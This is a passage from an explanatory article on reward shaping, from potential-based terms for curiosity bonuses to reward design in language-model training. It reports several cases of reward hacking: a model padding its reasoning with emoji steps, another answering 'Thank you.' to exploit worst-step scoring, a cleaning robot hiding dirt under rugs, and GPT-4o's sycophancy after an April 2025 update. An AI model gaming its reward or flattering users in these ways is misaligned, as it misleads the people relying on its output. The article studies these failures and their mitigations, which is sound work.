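The delay may also teach the agent to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal, if all the bonuses are positive and a large penalty arrives at the end. A normalised version of the method reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that on average neither the early steps nor the last one looks good or bad.

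### Taking it back sooner

In generalised reward matching, Forbes and colleagues let the designer choose when to take each bonus back. With a delay of D steps, the added term at step t is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − (the bonus from D steps earlier)/γᴰ

On the last step, the algorithm subtracts any bonuses it has not yet subtracted. A delay of zero removes the bonus, and a delay longer than the episode gives the method in the previous section. The designer can also subtract one bonus in parts over several steps, provided the parts add up to the whole bonus. Forbes and colleagues prove that this family of methods covers every potential-based term that preserves the optimal policies, even if the potential depends on the agent's whole history.

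With a delay of one step, the robot that spins three times and delivers receives 1.8, −1.1, −0.4 and −0.67. These also add up to zero after discounting, and each penalty is smaller than 4.25. But the agent receives the penalty on the next step, so it may learn to ignore the bonus before it has helped.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on the 8×8 version of DoorKey, with a limit of 640 steps per episode. The agent earned a bonus of α/n for its nth visit to a square, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. The table shows the average episode length at the end of training for the normalised versions of the repairs.

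| Method | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training steps needed in the second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | Never learned |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.1 million |
| Taken back at the end | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.3 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.2 million |
| Taken back after 1 step | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.7 million |

In the second setting, the agent needed a bonus to learn the task at all, but with the plain bonus it took far more steps than necessary to reach the goal. Taking the bonus back after 10 steps removed most of the extra steps and cut the training time to a fifth. When the bonus was taken back at the end of each episode, episodes still took 51 steps, so this agent hadn't reached the best policy even after 10 million steps of training.

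Without normalisation, the agent whose bonus came back at the end never learned the task in the second setting. The results are less certain than the table suggests, because the reported variation is between 16 parallel copies of the environment, not between separate training runs.

The researchers also tested random network distillation on cliff walking, a small grid where the agent must walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal. The shortest route takes 13 steps, and an agent without a bonus found it after about 500 episodes. Adding the bonus interfered with learning. In the earlier of the two papers, agents with the plain bonus never reached the goal, while those with the normalised repair did as well as agents without a bonus. In the later paper, agents with the plain bonus needed about 4,000 episodes to catch up.

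A longer cliff, where the goal was much harder to find, gave less consistent results. The earlier paper reports significantly higher returns with the repaired bonus than with no bonus, although no agent learned to reach the goal reliably. In the later paper, agents without a bonus reached the goal and did as well as any other agents. So the cliff experiments support the claim that the repairs prevent distraction, but they provide little evidence on whether a repaired bonus helps an agent explore.

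### Fading the bonus to zero

A designer can also let the agent use the bonus early in training and then remove it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, call their version policy-invariant explicit shaping. It leaves the task reward alone and learns two sets of values, Q(s, a) for the task and A(s, a) for the added advice. The agent chooses the action with the highest

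Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, only the task matters.

Behboudian and colleagues had first tried to repair Harutyunyan and colleagues' method for turning any reward into a potential. Their correction preserved the optimal policy, but good advice then slowed learning. With the fading weight, good advice sped up learning on a 20×20 grid and on a pole-balancing task. On a grid of four squares, an agent rewarded for moving away from the goal still ended up taking the shortest route to it.

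The weakness is that C is hard to choose. On the tiny grid, the best value was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice, so a designer who isn't sure whether the advice is good won't know which to use. The weight may also have to fall a long way before the best policy becomes optimal again. If the parcel robot has no step limit and earns 1.2 for every spin, endless spinning remains optimal until the weight falls to 0.83 with gamma at 0.9, or to 0.083 with gamma at 0.99. In the second case, the wrong policy is optimal for more than nine tenths of the fade.

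### Correcting only the harmful part

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping changes the bonus only where it would make the agent prefer the wrong action. The method compares two quantities for each action. L is the task return that the agent loses by taking the action instead of following its usual policy, and G is what it gains in bonuses, now and later. The algorithm then adds a correction to the bonus:

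- if L is positive, the smaller of 0 and L − G − ε
- otherwise, the larger of 0 and L − G

Here ε is a tiny positive number. If an action is worse for the task but gains more in bonuses than it loses in task reward, the correction reduces the bonus until the action's total is just below that of the better action. If an action is at least as good for the task but loses too much in bonuses, the correction adds enough to offset the shortfall.

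For the parcel robot, a first spin loses 1 and earns a bonus of 1.8, so the algorithm cuts that bonus to just under 1. A second spin also loses 1 but earns only 0.9, so the algorithm leaves its bonus unchanged. Delivering at once is still the best policy, the robot can keep collecting these bonuses throughout training, and the episode doesn't have to end.

The correction keeps the best policy best, but it doesn't preserve the ranking of the policies below it. If every spin earned 1.2, the algorithm would cut each bonus to just under 1, and endless spinning would earn almost 10. That is less than delivering the parcel earns, but far more than the 4 for dropping it. A robot that hadn't discovered delivery would still learn to spin.

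These examples use the true optimal values. The practical version replaces them with two learned estimates for the agent's current policy, one of future task rewards and one of future bonuses. These estimates determine whether an action counts as worse and how much the algorithm changes that action's bonus. The proof in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* assumes exact values, and that training won't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Estimates are least reliable early in training, so a second version phases the correction in gradually.

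### The four repairs in Montezuma's Revenge

Small grids are a weak test of a curiosity bonus because agents can often solve them without one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* compares all four repairs in Montezuma's Revenge, using random network distillation to generate the bonus. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

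| Method | Training runs | Final score compared with the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Taken back at the end | 1 for each version | Never scored |
| Taken back after 1 step, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| Taken back after 1 step, not normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| Faded to zero by halfway | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| Corrected from the start | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant |
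| Correction phased in | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| Correction phased in, bonus halved | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant |

The agents whose bonus was subtracted at the end of the episode failed because the subtraction had to be scaled up to offset discounting. An episode could last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99, so canceling a bonus of 1 from the first step could require subtracting more than 10¹⁹ at the end. Penalties of this size disrupted learning so badly that the agents stood still at every step. Subtracting the bonus sooner worked better, and a delay of one step worked best of those tried, but it still scored below the plain bonus.

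Agents with the fading bonus scored well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. The guarantee took effect as the bonus disappeared, but the agents still needed the bonus to explore.

The evidence that the correction helps is weaker than the evidence that the other repairs fail. Only one of its three versions was significantly better than the plain bonus, and its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after adjusting for three comparisons. The early success of the fading bonus also suggests that the usual bonus was too large to begin with, and the agents with a halved bonus and a phased-in correction learned faster than the others. The experiments didn't test a halved bonus without the correction, so halving the bonus might produce some of the gain on its own. The higher scores also don't show that the correction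 preserved the optimal policy, because there is no evidence that any of these agents came close to it.

### Rewarding what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking curiosity bonuses back at the end of an episode. An agent that has explored part of a maze still knows about it in the next episode, so the information hasn't lost its value. They instead use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state includes both the agent's physical situation and its entire history of observations, actions and rewards. The agent starts with probabilities for which environment it is in and updates them as it learns.

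In this framework, a state's value comes partly from where the agent is and partly from what it has found out. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as how much the agent's history increases the best return it can expect. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because the agent can search elsewhere next time. Watching random images has none, however surprising they are, so surprise is a poor reward in that case.

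They define the potential φ on the history h, so the added term is

F = γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

Suppose an agent has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and φ is the number of different levers it has tried. With gamma at 0.9 and 50 levers tried, the shaping term adds 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 to the reward for pulling a new lever and −5 for pulling an old one, a difference of 0.9 in favor of the new lever. Once the agent has tried all 100, the term adds −10 to every pull, so it no longer affects the agent's choice.

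Lidayan and colleagues prove that in meta-learning, where a training system searches for a good learning algorithm, a potential on the history never changes which algorithms are best on average over the possible environments. No other kind of term can guarantee this. For ordinary training, they prove that if the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, the best policy under the shaped reward eventually comes as close as we like to the best task return. Early on, a policy can still gain from the term by discovering something new, but under these conditions the potential must eventually almost stop rising, which leaves almost nothing to gain from the term.

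This guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary potentials, which holds from the first step of training. The difference is deliberate, because the temporary advantage encourages the agent to explore.

In an experiment with the 100 levers, agents with this term tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the right one. Agents with a bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the right lever and others, because they earned more from the variety than they lost by leaving the right one.

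In a meta-learning test, each learning algorithm had ten pulls on two levers, which paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Lidayan and colleagues counted the pulls on whichever lever paid out first. The system found the best strategy sooner when they used this count as a potential. When they used it directly as a bonus, the system produced algorithms that stuck with that lever even if it was the worse one.

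The largest test was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. With a direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the agent lost reward whenever the car rolled back. When the potential was instead a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, rolling back no longer reduced it, and the agent explored farther and reached the goal sooner.

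All three problems are small, and a designer has to find a measure of knowledge that has a limit and never falls. Prediction error doesn't qualify, because it goes up and down. For an agent facing the screen of random images, Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding improvement in the prediction network's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. They add an ordinary potential based on how unfamiliar each state is, as measured by a second network that stays fixed during each episode. The agent can't keep improving its best accuracy by watching random images, and any reward it gains from the potential by reaching an unfamiliar view is subtracted when it leaves.

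## Does the test carry over to the training of language models?

We can treat a language model as an agent, like the parcel robot. It writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual formal description, in which the state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The policy is the model's probability of choosing each possible token in a given state.

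The reward usually comes when the response is complete. For a maths problem, it can come from a checker, a program that compares the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for requests such as advice or a poem, so developers use a reward model, a second neural network trained on human choices between pairs of answers.

The discount factor is usually 1 and every response ends, so we can often treat a whole response as a single action. A policy's expected return is then the average score of its responses, taken over prompts and the model's random sampling. An added term can reorder policies if it adds more reward to some responses than to others for the same prompt.

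### Offsets that depend only on the prompt

Suppose two answers to a prompt score 3 and 1, and the designer adds 10 to the score of every answer to that prompt. The scores become 13 and 11. Because the model doesn't choose its prompts, every policy's return changes by the same amount, as it does with a potential-based term, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, depends on this fact. It trains a language model directly from human choices between answers, without a separate reward model. In the derivation, an answer's score is the sum of a quantity computed from the model's own probabilities and an amount that depends only on the prompt. Computing that amount would require summing over every possible answer, but it cancels because the method uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the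 same prompt.

Other methods deliberately subtract an offset to make learning steadier. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model answer each prompt several times and subtracts the group's average score, which removes any offset that depends only on the prompt. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Shen and colleagues that subtracts the average score of answers from an earlier, fixed model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The fixed model's answers don't depend on the policy being trained, so this offset can't change which answer is best either.

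### Length and format

A bonus or penalty for length, layout or style depends on the response, so it can change how answers rank. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues subtract 0.01 for every token beyond 300. A 420-token answer with a score of 3 would drop to 1.8, below a 280-token answer with a score of 2. If the original scores were right, the penalty now ranks the worse answer higher, but it may have corrected a mistake if the reward model overrates long answers.

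Format bonuses are common when a program has to read the output. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and adds a format bonus with a weight of 0.5. If the bonus is 1 for the required layout and 0 otherwise, a wrong answer in the right layout scores −0.5, far below the 1 for a correct answer in the wrong layout.

But a model is rarely certain to be right. Suppose it solves a kind of problem 70% of the time when it writes freely and 60% of the time in the required layout. Its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when it writes freely and 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 when it uses the layout. Because the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2, a bonus of 0.5 offsets a drop in accuracy of 25 percentage points, so the best policy is to use the layout if it lowers accuracy by less than that. The ten-point drop here may be acceptable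 to a designer whose program has to read the output, but it is a loss for someone who cares only about correct answers.

### Rewards for reasoning steps

A solution to a hard maths problem can take many steps, and checking only the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. Developers therefore sometimes add scores from a process reward model, a network trained to judge each step.

The obvious way to use these scores is to add them up, but the total then grows with the number of steps. If a correct answer earns 1 and each good-looking step earns 0.2, a correct solution with five such steps scores 1 + 1 = 2, while a wrong one with twelve scores 2.4.

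Rewarding the change in score at each step removes the gain from padding. The score counts as 0 before the first step and again at the end. The wrong solution then earns 0.2 on its first step and nothing on the next eleven, and it loses the 0.2 at the end. Its total reward is 0, compared with 1 for the correct solution.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the padding problem in practice. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained with a reward of 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step. It learned to write steps of a single word or emoji. In one response these steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but there were so many that the response earned 146.42 in total.

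Their repair pays for differences in a slightly unusual way. If the steps score r₁, r₂ and so on, step k earns rₖ − rₖ₊₁. The last step but one keeps its whole score, and the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. The sum is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r₍K−1₎ = r₁

where K is the number of steps. So the score of the first step survives, and the model writes the first step. The remainder is not a prompt-only offset, and it can still change which response is best. Suppose a polished opening scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, while a clumsy opening scores 0.5 and leads to one 75% of the time. The totals are 0.9 + 3.5 = 4.4 and 0.5 + 3.75 = 4.25, so the opening that works less often wins. The distortion is limited, though, because r₁ can't exceed 1, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

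A second difference from a potential-based term is that the reward for step k depends on the score of the next step, which the model hasn't written yet. Learning algorithms credit each step with the rewards from that point on, and Gao and colleagues show that this credit equals the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. The algorithm therefore still favours steps that look good. A model that is ready to finish gets slightly more credit if it writes another good-looking step first, but the extra credit is at most one step's score, however much padding follows.

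Gao and colleagues also tried clipping, which subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero. Good steps then add nothing to the reward and poor ones reduce it, so the model can't gain reward by padding its solution with extra steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
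|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| With step scores added up | 11.2% after one pass through the data, then worse |
| With clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| With differences | 30.7% |
| With both | 31.4% |

The repairs prevented the collapse but improved accuracy little over rewarding correct answers only. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, using both repairs changed this measure of accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points relative to that baseline. Under two familiar remedies, penalizing each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, repetitive solutions could still score higher than correct ones.

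### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) values a response by its lowest-scoring step instead of summing the step scores. A response with twelve steps that each score 0.2 is then worth 0.2, the same as one with five such steps.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, was trained with summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five sets of maths problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The process reward model gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to faulty calculations, so the model learned to write the remarks and leave out the calculations. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

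The worst-step rule has its own bias, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. A solution with steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.6, while a single pleasant remark scored 0.9 gets 0.9. Around update 270, the model started to exploit this. The scores went up while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the responses shrank to "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the process reward model processing text from left to right, which means its score for a step cannot depend on whether a solution follows.

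In the run that ended this way, the step scores replaced the reward for correct answers instead of being added to it, so this was not strictly reward shaping. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model with the worst-step rule and a checker, which had the answers to a tenth of their 8,000 problems and added a reward of 1 for each of those the model got right. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy reached 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for the checker alone. Nearly all of the gain over the checker alone came from one of the five test sets, the AMC23 competition, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. The results on the other four were much closer, so the stable training is better evidence for using the checker than the higher average is. The stability also depended on the worst-step rule, because training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates with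 or without the checker.

A per-step reward can also be added by accident. Learning algorithms subtract a baseline, such as an average reward, to see whether a response did better than expected. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step. A response with more steps therefore lost more than one with the same total reward but fewer steps, and the model ended up putting everything into one very long step. The constant per-step reward that made the parcel robot linger or hurry had the same effect. Subtracting the baseline token by token avoided the problem.

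The checker can fail too. In another run, with the weight on the step scores doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Rewarding the difference a tool makes

Feng and colleagues use a difference of scores for another purpose. Their model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge a picture. A crop may reveal a detail needed for the answer, or it may be useless or misleading. A reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish these cases.

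They interrupt the model for an answer just before it uses the tool and again after it has studied the result. The added term is the checker's score for the second answer minus its score for the first. A crop that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 − (−1) = 2, one that makes a right answer wrong earns −2, and one that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.

For comparison, they trained a model on the sum of the two scores. The model learned to raise both by writing its conclusion early, where the interruptions would copy it. An early conclusion raises both scores by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. The model's accuracy reward climbed fastest at first, then stalled and finished below that of a model trained on the final answer alone. The model trained on the sum averaged 67.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the model trained on the difference.

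Feng and colleagues note that the difference has the form of a potential-based term without discounting, where a state's potential is the score the model would get if it had to answer there. But the guarantee requires the sum to run from the prompt to the end of the response, and this term covers only the middle part. The sum therefore still depends on the answer before the tool call, which the model controls. If we apply their weight of 0.15 to the raw difference, a model that is right all along earns 1, while one that is wrong before the tool call and right after it earns 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3. The raw term would therefore favour a model that withheld the right answer until after the tool call. The published results show no sign of this, since accuracy rose and responses became shorter during training.

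Feng and colleagues add a caveat about normalisation, which in GRPO means subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing by the spread. Normalising the total reward this way would leave the best answer to each prompt unchanged. But Feng and colleagues normalise the final-answer reward and the tool term separately before combining them, so the weight between the two keeps changing. If the tool helps in one of eight attempts, that attempt's 2 becomes about 2.6. If it helps in four, each 2 becomes 1. They also switch the tool term off when a call has done harm, and leave the penalty to the final-answer reward. They use the link to potentials to argue for the term's form, but say it doesn't guarantee that the whole method keeps the best policy.

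### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers usually start from a model that already writes well. They keep a frozen copy as a reference and penalise the new model for drifting away from it. Gao and colleagues, for example, maximise the average of

score − β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the new model and the reference give to the response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

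This penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, unlike the other added terms so far, so a mixture of answers can be strictly better than any single answer. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with scores of 1.0 and 0.8. The reference policy gives the better one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, and β is 0.1. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the better answer.

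With the penalty, the expression above must be equal for both answers at the optimum. Otherwise the model could gain by moving some probability from one to the other. It follows that

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp( score(y) / β )

This is 0.1 × e¹⁰ for the better answer and 0.9 × e⁸ for the other, a ratio of about 0.82 to 1, so the better answer gets only 45% of the probability. Both answers then have a penalised score of about 0.85. This score depends on the prompt, the reference and β, but not on the answer, so it cancels in direct preference optimisation.

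The average score at this optimum is 0.89 instead of 1.0. Halving β to 0.05 would raise the better answer's share to 86%. At β = 1, its share would be 12%, hardly more than in the reference.

So the penalty fails even the weakest of the three guarantees. Designers intend this because a reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become less trustworthy as the model being trained moves away from them. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model's scores fell, but a separate language model acting as judge preferred the answers more often. Feng and colleagues, who used a checker, left the penalty out.

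### Transforming the score

In work on language models, "reward shaping" often means passing the score through a function rather than adding a term to it. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steepest around zero and flattens at both ends.

The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so the best single answer to each prompt stays the same. The ranking of mixtures of answers can change, though, because averaging the scores after applying the sigmoid is not the same as applying it to their average.

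| Policy | Average score | Average after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Always scores 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Scores 0 or 5 with equal chance | 2.5 | 0.75 |

The gamble scores higher than the alternative before the transformation and lower after it. The gamble could represent a model that answers half of its prompts brilliantly and the other half badly, and the alternative could represent one that answers them all decently. A designer might well prefer the second model, even though it ranks lower under the original score.

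With a reference penalty, the sigmoid also moves the optimum. It turns scores of 1.0 and 0.8 into 0.731 and 0.690. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04 while the penalty stays the same size, so the better answer's share falls from 45% to 14%. Even rescaling the scores moves the optimum, since dividing every score by 10 is the same as multiplying β by 10.

Fu and colleagues propose a method called Preference As Reward. They take the reward model's score for the new answer, subtract its score for an answer from the reference model, and apply the sigmoid. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. By default they average this over ten reference answers, although a single one worked about as well. They argue that a reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, then level off, because very high scores are the least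 reliable.

They tested it on Gemma2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's answers to those of the starting model, adjusted for length. The last column uses the checkpoint (saved copy) that did best on a separate test set, so its figures can be lower than those in the middle column.

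| Treatment of the score | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to a range around the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by the running average and spread | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Rescaled by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Without any mitigation, the model's score kept rising while its answers got worse. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and celestial gardens. Preference As Reward prevented this, and it still worked during a second pass through the data, when rescaling by the extremes no longer did. But the best checkpoint from training without mitigation was just as good. The method gives a developer more time to stop training, and Fu and colleagues expect hacking to appear if training goes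 on for long enough.

The preserved ranking of single answers explains little of this. An untransformed score and its sigmoid agree on the best answer to every prompt, yet only the run with the untransformed score ended in nonsense. Rescaling by the extremes helped a great deal, even though it is a linear change except when the extremes drift, while rescaling by the average and spread did not. This may be partly because smaller rewards give the reference penalty more weight. Fu and colleagues put more emphasis on the critic, which they found learns badly from large rewards. When they switched to GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no hacking even with the untransformed score. The score ranked the answers as before, so the difference must have come from how the algorithm learns.

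### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains language models. OpenAI rates responses with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. For the update that the post discusses, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

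A signal like that depends on the response, so it can change how answers rank once its weight is large enough. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer is 0.2 lower on the main signal and 0.5 higher on approval, so it has the higher total when the weight on approval exceeds 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's explanation has the same structure. The company believes its changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably contributed because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

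The account shows that OpenAI added a reward signal of this kind and that the model it then released behaved in ways the company did not want, but it doesn't show that the signal was the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that other changes in the same update, including ones to memory and to the use of fresher data, may have contributed. It doesn't give the weights on the reward signals or report a test of this signal alone. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the thumbs-up signal made flattery the best policy, or whether flattery was already the best policy and the update only moved the model closer to it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

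The checks before the release had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and other measures. If users reward flattery, such a trial will favour the same answers as the new signal did in training. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because the users had responded well.

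## Is a change in the best policy the right test for reward hacking?

So far we have judged every added term by the task reward, assuming that reward expresses what the designer wants. Suppose the parcel robot breaks a vase every time it delivers, and the task reward ignores vases. Delivering earns 10 and dropping the parcel halfway earns 4, as before. When the designer finds the broken vase and adds a penalty of 7 for breaking one, delivering earns 3, and dropping the parcel becomes the best policy.

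Under the test we have used, the penalty is harmful because it changes the best policy from one with a task return of 10 to one with a task return of 4. But the designer added the penalty to get exactly this change. With any penalty below 6, the best policy would still have been the one that breaks vases.

### Terms that repair a reward

A potential-based penalty couldn't have helped, because the reward ranked the policies wrongly and a potential-based term never changes their ranking. If the designer gives states with a broken vase a potential of −7, the robot loses 7 when the vase breaks and gets it back when the episode ends, since the end state must have a potential of zero.

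The test can be defended because it compares two rewards without assuming which is right. If a broken vase is a loss of 7 to the customer, the true returns are 3 for delivering, 4 for dropping and 0 for spinning. The penalised reward ranks the policies in the same order as these returns, and the original task reward is the misleading one. The definition of a hackable pair is symmetric, so it detects the disagreement whichever reward is right, but the designer has to decide which one to trust.

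In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) build a training method on this kind of repair. They call a reward misspecified if its best policy earns less under the true reward than the best possible policy does. The task reward that ignores vases is misspecified because its best policy earns a true reward of 3 when 4 is possible. Any true reward equals the designer's reward plus some correction, so they train a neural network to supply the correction.

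The network learns from comparisons between two runs, one by a policy trained on the current reward and one by a reference policy, such as a simple hand-written rule. Suppose a person watches the robot deliver a parcel and break the vase, then watches it drop a parcel halfway, and prefers the second run. The original reward gives the delivery 10 and the drop 4, which contradicts the person's preference. The network could fix this by raising the score for dropping or lowering the score for delivering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer it towards lowering, because in most known cases of reward hacking the designer had rewarded something too generously. They also discourage corrections to runs that the original reward already ranks correctly, and they relax both rules as training goes on in case they don't suit the task.

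The sigmoid turns a run's lead in score into the probability that a person prefers that run. With a correction of −7 for delivering, dropping leads by 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers dropping is 73%. If people preferred dropping more often than that, the network would learn a larger correction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. A simulated judge made those comparisons, so the results don't show how well the method works when real people make mistakes.

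### A flaw that survives shaping

An added term can also leave the best policy under the reward unchanged when that policy is undesirable. If the reward ignores vases and the designer adds a well-chosen potential-based term, delivery stays optimal and the robot sooner learns to break vases.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example. A robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and empty it into the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering a patch and vacuuming it up each raise the count by 1. The true objective is the number of patches that reach the bin.

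Osei trained a neural network on changes in the sensor count, plus a potential-based term that guided the robot towards dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 episodes of 40 steps, the robot's final policy covered two patches and delivered none, with a sensor count of 23 out of a possible 24. It would have been hard to distinguish this policy from an honest one by the sensor count. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written honest policy delivered 3.6 patches on average and scored 23.9, while one that covered all the dirt scored 24.

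The sensor reward already favours covering. A trip to the bin takes time and earns nothing, so a robot that covers each patch and moves on gets its points sooner, and with a discount factor of 0.95 they are then worth more. The potential pointed the way to the bin but gave no lasting reward for going there. (Osei doesn't say whether the potential counts as zero when the episode stops after 40 steps, so the shaping may not have preserved the best policy exactly.)

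Osei then deliberately changed the best policy by adding a penalty of 2 for covering a patch or for still holding dirt at the end of the episode. Covering a patch then earned 1 − 2 = −1. The new final policy covered no patches and delivered two, again with a sensor count of 23.

In this grid, any patch that the sensor no longer counts as dirty has reached the bin, lies under a rug or is still inside the robot. The rise in the count therefore equals the number of deliveries plus penalized events, so subtracting 1 for each penalized event would leave the number of deliveries, apart from discounting. The penalty is a hand-written version of the correction that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn, and Osei could write it down because there were only two ways to cheat.

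The experiment is weaker evidence of how well the penalty works in training. The penalised robot also trained for 300 more episodes, and honest demonstrations made up half of each batch of its training data, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Osei used a single layout and reports one final policy for each method. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Both robots start from the same layout and finish with a count of 23, yet the paper reports a rise of 2 for one and 3 for the other. The penalised robot incurred one penalty without covering anything, so it ended the episode holding dirt, although Osei writes that it abandoned none.

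Whether the best policy changes is a separate question from whether anyone wants the resulting behaviour, and the parcel robot example can illustrate all four combinations of answers.

| | Wanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Best policy unchanged** | Potential-based term, no vase in the way: the robot delivers | Potential-based term, task reward ignores the vase: the robot delivers and breaks it |
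| **Best policy changed** | Penalty of 7 for breaking the vase: the robot drops the parcel halfway | Bonus of 1.2 per spin: the robot spins for ever |

The test checks whether an added reward changes the best policy, while reward hacking in the ordinary sense means earning reward through behavior the designer didn't want. The CoastRunners boat was reward hacking in this sense, but the test misses it because the boat circled for points in the game's own score, not for an added reward. The test works if the task reward is right, because the best policy is then what the designer wanted, and any change to it is for the worse unless it merely breaks a tie between equally good policies.

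Bahrpeyma makes a related point about language models. Potential-based shaping assumes that the task reward is known and correct, and anyone can check whether the shaping terms cancel. Developers who train on a reward model have no separate task reward to compare it with. They can only estimate statistically whether it still tracks people's wishes, and the answer can change during training.

### A potential is a first guess

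Even with a sound task reward and a potential-based term, a robot may never learn the best policy, because training time is limited and the result can depend on where learning starts. Wiewiora's 2003 proof shows how a potential affects that starting point.

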